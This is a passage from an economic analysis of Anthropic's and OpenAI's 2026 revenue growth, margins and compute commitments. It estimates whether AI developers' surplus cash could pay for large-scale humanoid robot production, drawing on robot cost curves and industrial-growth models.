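Anthropic's $81 billion is a better starting point because it has a date and a published method, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. But Ehsan notes that nobody outside the company has verified it, that holidays can distort it, and that it may include fees from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's rules. Booked revenue is more reliable. The press came close on that figure, reporting $16.8 billion for the third quarter nearly three weeks before the company filed just under $17.0 billion.

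### Coding agents and existing customers

Coding agents drove most of the jump in 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) names Claude Code and business adoption as the main reasons Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. InterCapital estimates that businesses provide about 85% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas OpenAI earns most of its money from consumers. That may be why coding agents helped Anthropic more than OpenAI.

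InterCapital also quotes Amodei as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. He was probably giving an annualized figure, because the run rate roughly tripled that quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would be 81-fold growth.

Much of the growth came from customers who were already paying. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much as they had then. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two measures cover the same business, roughly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year before.

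The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900, although many of the 11,900 may have been smaller customers a year earlier. EconoTimes reports that about 250 were spending at least $10 million.

This pattern fits both explanations that You and Bye give for revenue growth. Existing customers may have spent more because newer models could do more for them, or because they were gradually giving more employees access to tools they had already tested.

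### How much of the revenue replaced paid work

There is no good measurement of how much of this revenue replaced human pay, but a rough calculation suggests it was well under half. Suppose the whole $131 billion had come from replacing remote workers at a tenth of their pay, with customers buying no more work than before. AI would then have replaced $1.3 trillion of pay, or about 7% of the middle estimate for remote pay worldwide. Most of the job losses would have fallen on programmers and a few other office occupations, where businesses use AI most, and losses on that scale would be hard to miss in employment statistics.

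Most of the money probably paid for additional work rather than work that AI took over from people. In an extreme case, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day by August and was still employed. The revenue growth is therefore stronger evidence that people will buy much more cognitive work when it becomes cheap than it is that AI has replaced many workers.

A developer can spend its revenue on robots whether its AI replaces existing work or adds to it, but the difference affects how long revenue growth can last. A firm that replaces an employee can pay for the AI out of the salary it saves. A firm that keeps all its programmers and buys them $50,000 of AI each has to find the money elsewhere, and will keep paying only if the extra software raises revenue or cuts other costs. Revenue from added work may also disappear faster in a recession, because a firm can reduce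 its AI usage without rehiring anyone.

### Extrapolating to $1 trillion and $10 trillion

Starting from $131 billion on 31 October 2026, the combined run rate of the two companies would reach $1 trillion and $10 trillion on these dates if growth were constant:

| Growth each year | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | September 2028 | October 2030 |
| 2× | October 2029 | early 2033 |
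| 1.5× | November 2031 | mid-2037 |

If their revenue doubled every year, the pair would reach the middle estimate of $1.8 trillion in about August 2030. Their booked revenue for a full year would reach that level about six months later.

These dates are not forecasts, because the two companies' revenue growth has never stayed constant for long. Their revenue grew threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025. Growth was far faster in early 2026, but by the autumn it had slowed to roughly twofold a year. The 2× row is based on only a few months of data, during which both companies had trouble with their models. Another advance as important as coding agents could bring back faster growth.

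The $10 trillion column needs even more caution. That sum is about 8% of the world output that the IMF projects for 2026 and more than half of the middle estimate for remote pay, so the companies could not earn it from programming alone. They would also need enough chips to do the work. If AI revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as the current world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who call this extrapolating "very naively".

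Their more modest milestone is combined revenue of more than $300 billion a year by August 2027. If the companies reach it and AI keeps improving until then, they think AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops at that point, because customers will still be adopting existing AI. At the autumn's pace of 1.9- to 2.4-fold growth a year, the pair's revenue would reach about $220 billion to $270 billion a year by the end of that month, somewhat below the milestone.

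### Earlier forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known early projections of AI revenue in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected that a large technology company would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026, an extrapolation he made "very naively", in his own words. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was lower, though together they had just passed $100 billion. Aschenbrenner was thinking of companies such as Google and Microsoft, whose AI sales are hard to separate from their other sales. His projection was fairly accurate for a two-year extrapolation of such rapid growth.

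AI 2027 underestimated revenue growth in 2026. Its leading developer, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion that year. Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion by the end of September and must have passed $35 billion in October. Even if its run rate didn't grow after October, it would finish the year with about $53 billion, or 50% more than OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than their forecast for later years. To match OpenBrain's run rate of $191 billion in October 2027, Anthropic's would have to grow 2.4-fold in a year, which is almost exactly the annual rate at which it grew between the end of July and the end of October 2026.

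The companies' own forecasts have been both too high and too low. Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, and it reached more than $65 billion. It also projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and booked $11.6 billion. In December 2025 Amodei told Fortune (2026) that a world in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world", and Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's by the end of July.

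OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of November was about 20% below its internal outlook, which must have been a little over $60 billion. OpenAI was also behind its year-end target, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Trails Internal Year-End Revenue-Growth Target as 2026 Nears* (2026). It made these plans after a quarter in which its revenue grew by half, so it may have expected that growth to continue.

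It is too early to tell whether Amodei's forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030 will come true. If the whole market's revenue was about $200 billion a year in August 2026, doubling every year would bring it to about $2 trillion by the end of 2029, while growing 1.5× a year would bring it to less than $800 billion.

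## What is left after paying for computing, and how much of it goes to robots

AI developers can buy robots only with investors' money or with the revenue left after paying for chips, data centres and staff. Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed guide to how much is left, because the company had to publish them before selling shares.

### A dollar of Anthropic's revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of just under $17.0 billion and spent $17.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million, its only profitable quarter in the past seven according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The table divides each dollar of revenue among the main costs. The second-quarter compute figures come from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), and the third-quarter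 figures come from Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

| Per dollar of revenue | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Stock-based pay and matched donations | about 11 cents | 18 cents |
| Everything else, such as salaries and marketing | about 33 cents | 27 cents |
| Operating result | 8 cents profit | 3 cents loss |
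| Adjusted operating result | 19 cents profit | 15 cents profit |

The adjusted third-quarter result leaves out $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*, 2026). Neither cost used cash, so the adjusted margin is the better guide to what Anthropic could have spent on robots. But pay in shares is a cost to the other shareholders, and Anthropic has promised employees another $32.3 billion of shares that it has yet to record as an expense.

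(The company's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Nearly all of that came from its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, which rose in value along with the company. That also cost no cash.)

The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% because compute costs rose by ten cents per dollar of revenue while other costs fell by about six. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of the quarter's total, under short-term contracts. Rijo quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. A premium of only about 18% would account for the whole fall in the margin.

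The $600 million of price cuts also lowered the margin. Adding that sum back to revenue, with costs unchanged, would raise the adjusted margin to about 17%. The effect was probably smaller, since lower prices must have attracted more usage. But price cuts are harder to reverse than a temporary shortage of compute.

Anthropic's finances look better measured by cash flow than by either margin. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of the year and that it spent $482 million on property and equipment. That left about $3.45 billion, or 21 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with an adjusted margin of 10%. Interest on its large cash holdings and customers' advance payments may explain part of the difference. If so, the 21 cents partly reflects money from investors and isn't a safe estimate of m,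 the surplus cash per dollar of revenue.

### Research takes most of the compute

Serving customers is a small part of Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) puts it at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That is down from about 88 cents a year earlier, because revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers grew less than two and a half times.

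Research and development cost $9.7 billion, or 60 cents per dollar. That must include researchers' pay as well as computing, because the company's whole compute bill for the half-year was $8.9 billion. Even if the entire $2.4 billion for serving customers went on compute, $6.5 billion of compute was left for research and other internal uses. (The division depends partly on how Anthropic allocates shared costs, so a different method could move some of them from research to serving.)

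A developer that stopped research could therefore have a very large margin, at least until its customers left for a better model. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

### Two generations of models

As Amodei's example showed, a developer can lose money even if each of its models is profitable. The money it has left depends on how fast its training costs grow. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training model A in the first year. In the second year, A brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, leaving $2 billion, twice what it cost to train. But the developer also spends $4 billion that year training model B, so it is $2 billion short overall.

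In the third year B does just as well for its size. It brings in $12 billion and costs $4 billion to run, leaving $8 billion. Whether the developer has anything to spare now depends on the price of model C:

| Cost of training model C | Compared with B | Cash left in the third year | Surplus cash per dollar of revenue (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 times | −$8 billion | −0.67 |
| $8 billion | 2 times | nothing | 0 |
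| $6 billion | 1.5 times | $2 billion | 0.17 |
| $4 billion | the same | $4 billion | 0.33 |

More generally,

**m = (k − g) / R**

where R is the revenue a model brings in per dollar of training cost (3 in the example), k is what remains of that revenue after running costs (2), and g is the cost of the next model divided by the cost of the current one. The developer has surplus cash only if g is smaller than k. A margin of 0.3, the value used earlier for a mature business, requires training costs to have almost stopped growing.

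The example leaves out salaries and marketing, and it assumes each model sells for exactly a year. Customers often switch sooner, as Zhang and colleagues found for programming. A shorter sales period reduces both R and k.

Surplus cash for robots appears when training budgets stop growing quickly, but a developer may stop raising its budget because further research is no longer profitable. Revenue would probably be growing more slowly by then too, and rivals would have time to catch up and force prices down. Alternatively, k could rise because AI does so much more valuable work that each model earns many times its training cost. A developer could then keep multiplying its training budget and still have money for factories.

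### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic has already promised much of its future revenue to suppliers. EconoTimes reports that its purchase commitments and leases come to $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

These obligations have grown much faster than revenue. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments at about $265.6 billion in June 2026, nearly five times the $54.6 billion of six months earlier. Leases it had signed but not yet begun grew more than sixfold over the same six months, to about $321.4 billion.

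About $213.8 billion of the total might not be spent, because it belongs to agreements that Anthropic can end or that still have to meet some condition before they begin, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But the total omits another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under agreements with no fixed amount. Some contracts are also take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

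After the first $70.7 billion, payments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030. The revenue needed to cover them depends on how much Anthropic wants left over. The figures below assume that other costs stay at 27 cents per dollar, leave out donations and pay in shares, and count only the compute Anthropic has already committed to buy. The dates start from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

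| Surplus per dollar of revenue | Yearly revenue needed | Date if revenue doubles each year | Date if it grows 1.5× each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $161 billion | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| 15 cents, as in the third quarter | $202 billion | February 2028 | early 2029 |
| 30 cents, as in the earlier example | $273 billion | summer 2028 | October 2029 |

Williams also concludes that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending. That looks achievable, since even the slowest path in the table requires much less growth than Anthropic achieved in any recent year. But the requirement is probably higher, because a company that doubles its revenue will need more compute than it has ordered so far, as Mowshowitz expects, and its payments will probably be above the average by 2030.

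If revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would have about $59 billion of that left for compute after other costs, and would fall some $200 billion short of its commitments by the end of 2030. It could just about cover that gap. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and its share sale then raised up to $93.5 billion before fees, based on the 1.127 billion shares at $83 that Anthropic (2026) reported selling. A slowdown therefore probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, at least before 2031, but nearly all the money investors have given it would go to compute, leaving little for robots.

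Fixed commitments also make surplus cash less predictable. Suppose Anthropic had revenue of $273 billion, paid $117 billion for compute and kept a surplus of $82 billion. If revenue were 20% lower, the compute bill would stay the same and the surplus would fall by about half, to $42 billion. At the end of June, Anthropic had customer contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. A board in that position would have good reason to keep a large reserve instead of ordering factories that take years to build.

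### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has no surplus cash to divide between chips and robots. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those figures come from leaked accounts that the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, which supplies much of OpenAI's compute and owns part of the company.

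OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter, which Landymore reports as $13.5 billion, was somewhat smaller relative to revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so revenue for the quarter was probably no more than $12.5 billion, which is still less than the loss.

OpenAI's obligations are less clear than Anthropic's because it hasn't had to publish a prospectus. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, or around $120 billion a year. If OpenAI spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic recently did, it would need revenue of about $207 billion a year, four times its current run rate. But a spending target is easier to cut than a signed contract,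 and some of the $1.4 trillion may never have been binding.

Large losses can disappear quickly. Anthropic's compute bill was 160% of its revenue in 2025, and within two quarters a jump in sales had given it an operating profit. OpenAI would need a similar jump, but its revenue was flat in October and November.

### The case for higher margins

Anthropic may need expensive short-term compute only temporarily. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. It would therefore have had to order capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025, when its revenue was mostly below $1 billion a quarter. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its needs, and it filled the gap at short notice and at high prices. The capacity it has ordered since then should arrive over the next two years.

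Part of this capacity belongs to a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which the company leases chips and places them in data centres that other firms run for it. The first of these data centres opened in 2026. Anthropic expects the plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity and to make it less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI.

If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by buying long-term compute instead, which would have raised its adjusted margin from 15% to 24%. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third.

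There are three reasons for caution. First, Anthropic's competitors are also signing long contracts, and if everyone's costs fall, competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Second, a long contract can become expensive. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expected, a price fixed for five years would be four times the going rate by the end, though chips have been scarce enough lately that prices may fall more slowly. Third, some of Anthropic's agreements for power and buildings last 20 years, rise in price every year and require it to pay for fuel without any cap.

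The third is how much capacity to order. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they buy too much, the idle chips reduce their margins, and if they buy too little, customers run into usage limits and may go to a rival. Anthropic bought too little in 2025. With $900.9 billion of commitments, buying too much would now cost far more.

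A higher operating margin might also free less cash than it seems to. When a developer rents compute from a cloud company, the whole cost reduces its operating profit. When it buys or leases the chips itself, part of the payment can appear elsewhere in its accounts, as equipment spending or lease repayments. Anthropic expects a growing part of its compute spending to take these forms, so from 2027 its cash from operations will be a less reliable guide to what it could spend on robots.

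### What AI developers do in robotics

The leading AI developers all have some connection to robots, but most of them supply software or buy small stakes in other companies.

OpenAI has the longest history of starting and stopping work on robots. In 2019 it trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. By 2021 it had closed the team, partly because it could make faster progress in fields with more data, and by early 2025 it was hiring hardware engineers for a new one. It has also bought minority stakes in the robot companies Figure, 1X and Physical Intelligence. Each funding round raised tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a tiny amount compared with OpenAI's compute bill.

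Google DeepMind probably has the most substantial research programme. In March 2025 it released Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that directly controls a robot's movements using camera images and spoken or written instructions. It also released a companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER, which is designed for spatial reasoning and planning tasks. Improved versions of both came out in September 2025. Google DeepMind doesn't mass-produce robots itself, and the manufacturers it works with, such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, build the bodies and pay most of the cost of factories.

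Meta set up a humanoid robot team in 2025 inside Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. Meta executives have described the software as the main product, which other companies could license for their own robots.

Amazon spends the most on actual machines. It had a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025, mostly wheeled units and mechanical arms, and has made its own since it bought the manufacturer Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012. Amazon invested in these robots to lower the cost of delivering parcels, which is good evidence that a company will buy robots by the hundred thousand when they save money. But it paid for them with money from its shops and cloud services, so they are no evidence that revenue from AI models will pay for robots.

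xAI is now part of SpaceX, while Optimus belongs to Tesla, another of Elon Musk's companies.

Anthropic's best-known robotics project is an experiment from November 2025 called Project Fetch. Eight employees with no robotics background formed two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. That team completed more of the tasks and took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. The experiment suggests that Claude could make robotics engineers more productive, but the robot cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

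### The current reinvestment share

None of these companies publishes enough to calculate r, the share of surplus cash that goes to robots and robot factories, but Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, or 12% of its cash from operations. If all of that had gone to robots, r would have been only 0.12, but most of it must have gone to offices, computers and data centre equipment. Nearly all of Anthropic's long-term commitments are for compute, which also suggests that little goes to robots.

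The true value of r at Anthropic is probably below 0.01. At its first-half pace, the company's operations bring in about $7.9 billion of cash a year, so 1% would be $79 million, enough for a robotics team of nearly 80 people at $1 million each. There is no sign of a programme that large. (Strictly, a research team's pay comes out before surplus cash, so it lowers m instead of raising r. The comparison is only meant to give a sense of scale.)

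OpenAI has no surplus cash yet, so r, the share of it that goes to robots, is undefined. Any money it spends on robots comes from its investors. Google, Meta and Amazon have large surpluses, but these come mostly from advertising, shopping and cloud services, so we could learn little from their robotics budgets about how a company spends money from automated cognitive work.

The 0.25 in the earlier example would therefore require a major change of strategy. At Anthropic's first-half pace, it would mean spending about $2 billion a year on robots, more than the roughly $1.6 billion that all the humanoids made in 2025 would have cost at $100,000 each.

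### What the companies plan

Altman has come closest to endorsing a robot buildout. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagined making the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means and then having them run the supply chain that builds more robots, chip factories and data centres. He didn't say who would pay for the first million. In January 2026 OpenAI asked American manufacturers for proposals to make parts for data centres, consumer devices and robots. This suggests some interest in the supply chain, but the request doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

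Anthropic's published plans are mostly about compute. The company says its spending supports research, new models, customer demand and its own use of Claude. If AI can speed up AI research, compute may be the most profitable use of Anthropic's money for some years. Shulman's estimate that chips would pay for themselves in weeks would suggest this. Spending on compute first would delay any large purchase of robots until Anthropic either had more compute than it could use or found that a shortage of physical labour was holding up its data centres.

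Google DeepMind and Meta seem to prefer selling the controller over owning the factories. If that approach succeeds, r could stay close to zero at both companies even as robot production grows rapidly, because manufacturers and their investors would pay for the machines.

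## What a robot workforce would cost, and how much AI revenue could pay for it

Nobody yet sells a robot that can do most physical jobs. Estimates of its cost start from weaker machines and assume the price will fall as factories make more robots. The estimates range from $10,000 to $150,000, so the same budget could buy fifteen times as many robots at the lowest price as at the highest.

### What one robot costs

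Todd puts today's humanoids at about $100,000 each, and Forethought gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Binder's figure of $30,000 is a forecast for a later stage, when factories make as many robots as cars, and it depends on how quickly costs fall. In a longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he puts the current cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Todd forecasts the price with a learning curve, a rule of thumb in which a product's cost falls by the same percentage every time production doubles. For solar energy the fall was about 20%, and estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. A thousandfold increase in production is roughly ten doublings, so a fall of 20% each time gives

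**$100,000 × 0.8^10 ≈ $10,700**

which Todd rounds to $10,000. The result changes enormously with the learning rate:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Price after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 |
| 10% | $34,900 |
| 20% | $10,700 |
| 40% | $600 |

A price of $600 is hard to believe for 80 kilograms of motors, batteries and sensors, so a curve that steep would have to flatten out. Todd's 20% is a reasonable middle value. Forethought cites research in which costs across the whole economy halve after about three doublings, nearly the same rate. It also cites the investment firm ARK Invest's estimate that robot costs halve with every doubling, but ARK doesn't provide its raw data.

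### Prices and output in 2026

Chinese humanoid robots already sell for about $30,000. AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most $31,000 per robot, and probably less, since some of the revenue must have come from other products. Its rival Unitree charged an average of about $24,300 for a humanoid in the first nine months of 2025, down 36%, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree makes a 67% gross margin on its main model, the G1, at a price of $27,300, so each one would cost about $9,000 to make.

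The G1 couldn't replace a warehouse worker, though. A brokerage's teardown found that each arm can carry only 2 kilograms and that the battery lasts one to two hours (Wallstreetcn, *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot*, 2026). A robot that lifted boxes all day would need stronger motors, more battery capacity and better hands. Bank of America put the parts for a Chinese humanoid at $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. It estimates that Western companies spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each pilot robot (Lichtenberg, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, 2026). A price of $30,000 therefore seems plausible for a capable robot once factories make millions of them, but too low for the first ones.

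Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and projects over 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The exact numbers are unknown. For the first half, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

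Few of these robots do the kind of work a robot buildout would require. Counterpoint finds that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. The rise in shipments strongly suggests that factories can make more humanoids, but it is weak evidence that employers want them as workers.

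Market forecasters expect far fewer robots than a mass buildout would need. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Bank of America, whose forecast of 90,000 for 2026 was nearly twice Counterpoint's, projects 1.2 million. At $30,000 each, even 1.2 million would cost only $36 billion a year.

### The price of two buildouts

Thirty million robots a year would be about a third of the number of cars the world makes. If they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 130 million full-time employees. Like Shulman, Todd also considers converting car factories to make a billion robots a year, and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. The table assumes developers have a surplus of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, like Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026, and spend all of it on robots.

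| | 30 million a year at $30,000 | 1 billion a year at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0.9 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Share of world investment in 2026 | 2.8% | 31% |
| AI revenue needed | $6 trillion | $67 trillion |

The larger buildout would require $67 trillion in revenue, slightly more than all the world's workers earn, so AI developers couldn't pay for it in an economy anything like today's. The revenue needed for the smaller one is within the range of the earlier estimates, but closer to the high estimate of $9.7 trillion than to the middle one of $1.8 trillion.

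The prices in the table don't quite match Todd's learning curve. His $10,000 price is for production of 10 million robots a year. The curve gives about $7,600 at 30 million a year and about $2,500 at a billion. At those prices, building 30 million robots a year would cost about $230 billion a year and need $1.5 trillion of AI revenue, less than the middle estimate. Building a billion a year would still need about $16 trillion. Whether AI revenue could pay for 30 million robots a year therefore depends as much on the learning rate as on the size of the AI market.

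OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $131 billion at the end of October 2026. At constant growth, it would reach $6 trillion on these dates:

| Growth each year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.5 | spring 2030 |
| 2× | 5.5 | spring 2032 |
| 1.5× | 9.4 | spring 2036 |

If the pair kept growing at their autumn 2026 pace, they would need four and a half to six years. But they would have to sustain that growth until their revenue was about a third of what employers now pay for remote work, so the later dates seem more realistic.

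A developer is also unlikely to spend its whole surplus on robots. The next table shows how much revenue would pay for 30 million robots a year at $30,000 each, depending on the surplus cash per dollar of revenue and the share of that surplus reinvested.

| Surplus per dollar of revenue | All spent on robots | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $6 trillion | $12 trillion | $24 trillion |
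| 30 cents | $3 trillion | $6 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 50 cents | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion | $7.2 trillion |

The middle revenue estimate, $1.8 trillion, would pay for 30 million robots a year only if developers kept half of that revenue and spent everything they kept on robots. If they kept 30 cents of each dollar and spent a quarter of that on robots, they could buy 4.5 million a year, just below Denain and Rivière's range for factory output at the end of 2030.

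### What today's surplus could buy

With revenue of $17 billion a quarter and a margin of 15%, Anthropic has about $10 billion a year left over. That would buy 340,000 robots at $30,000 each, nearly seven times as many humanoids as Counterpoint expects the industry to ship in 2026. Even at $100,000 each, it would buy about twice the forecast shipments. The $10 billion is more than double the $4.3 billion that Bank of America estimates investors put into humanoid robotics in 2025.

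A shortage of money at AI developers doesn't currently limit robot production. Anthropic probably spends less than 1% of its surplus on robots, which would buy at most 3,400 of them. The whole surplus would buy about 340,000, but manufacturers couldn't deliver that many next year.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

Binder calculates that a robot working all 8,760 hours of the year does about $260,000 worth of work at $30 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 robot would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

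This leaves out the cost of running the AI that controls the robot, which Todd thinks could be as high as $10 an hour at first. He assumes the AI would process 180,000 tokens an hour and uses the price of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model. The table adds this cost and also covers a robot that works half as fast as a person.

| Price of the robot | Value of an hour's work | AI cost per hour | Payback time |
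|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $30 | none | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | $30 | $10 | 9 weeks |
| $100,000 | $30 | $10 | 7 months |
| $100,000 | $15 | $10 | 2.3 years |

The last robot would be a bad purchase. Todd assumes that robots last three years and that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year, so buying and maintaining one would use up most of the $5 an hour left after paying for the AI. But Todd expects the AI's cost to fall by about two-thirds every year, which would take it from $10 an hour to about 37 cents in three years. A robot that loses money when it first goes on sale could therefore become profitable soon afterwards with the same hardware.

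In Forethought's basic calculation, a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Forethought also considers what happens when robots become so common that their makers need new factories. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owner spreads the cost over many years of production. But doubling the number of robots in a single year means paying for a whole new set of factories within that year.

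Suppose $20,000 of a robot's $100,000 cost pays for a factory, and the owner normally spreads the factory's cost over ten years. If the owner has to recover that cost in one year, the factory's share rises to $200,000 and the total to $280,000. Each robot then needs 14 months to earn back its cost. Building factories quickly raises the cost further, and Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double in one to two years instead of five months. It then lowers the estimate to about a year, assuming AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay might make up half the cost of a robot.

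Forethought puts more weight on another method, which compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth, so reproducing them would take about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. It also notes that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Doubling in one year would be twice as fast as some of the best recent examples, and would depend on AI being very good at running factories.

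### Would seed money be enough?

If robots can make more robots, developers may not have to pay for 30 million a year. They could buy the first few hundred thousand and use the proceeds to buy the rest. Going from 340,000 robots to 30 million takes about 6.5 doublings. If the number is still doubling every year at that point, factories will add another 30 million the following year, which is the rate of the smaller buildout.

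| Doubling time | Time from 340,000 to 30 million robots |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 6.5 years |
| 2 years | 13 years |

How quickly the number of robots doubles matters far more than the size of the first purchase. A developer that started with 3,400 robots and doubled that number every year would reach 30 million in about 13 years. Starting with 340,000 robots and doubling every two years would take about as long.

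Developers could also keep buying robots. If Anthropic's surplus doubled every year and the company spent it all on robots each year, it would have bought more than 30 million robots a little over four years after the first purchase.

Binder makes the same argument for a whole economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. He imagines that investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces. The time until total output doubles is

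**t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v/f)**

where f is the share of GDP that investors contribute, g is the growth rate of the automated sector, and v is the value of the capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. Since f is inside the logarithm, large changes in it have modest effects. Output doubles in about five years if investors contribute 13% of American GDP, roughly what the country now invests in buildings, equipment and housing. If they contribute only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve years.

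For the United States, 0.1% of GDP is about $32 billion a year. Anthropic's $10 billion would be about a third of that, which would add another year or two. In this model, a single developer's surplus would eventually be enough to start an industrial explosion, although outside investors could start it most of a decade sooner.

The weak assumption is that the automated sector can reproduce itself from the beginning. A robot that stacks shelves earns money but doesn't make robots. Its owner has to buy more from robot makers, who need motors, gears and chips from suppliers that may not be able to double their output in a year. If they can't, prices would rise and each doubling would take longer. A developer could avoid this only by paying for the suppliers' expansion too, which would cost much more than the first robots.

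### Binder's production schedule

Binder's 71-sector model of the transition takes suppliers into account. It starts on the day that AI and robots can replace all human labour, when there are almost no robots. It assumes that each robot costs $30,000. If all equipment runs day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity output takes 2.4 years to double, or about four with realistic construction delays.

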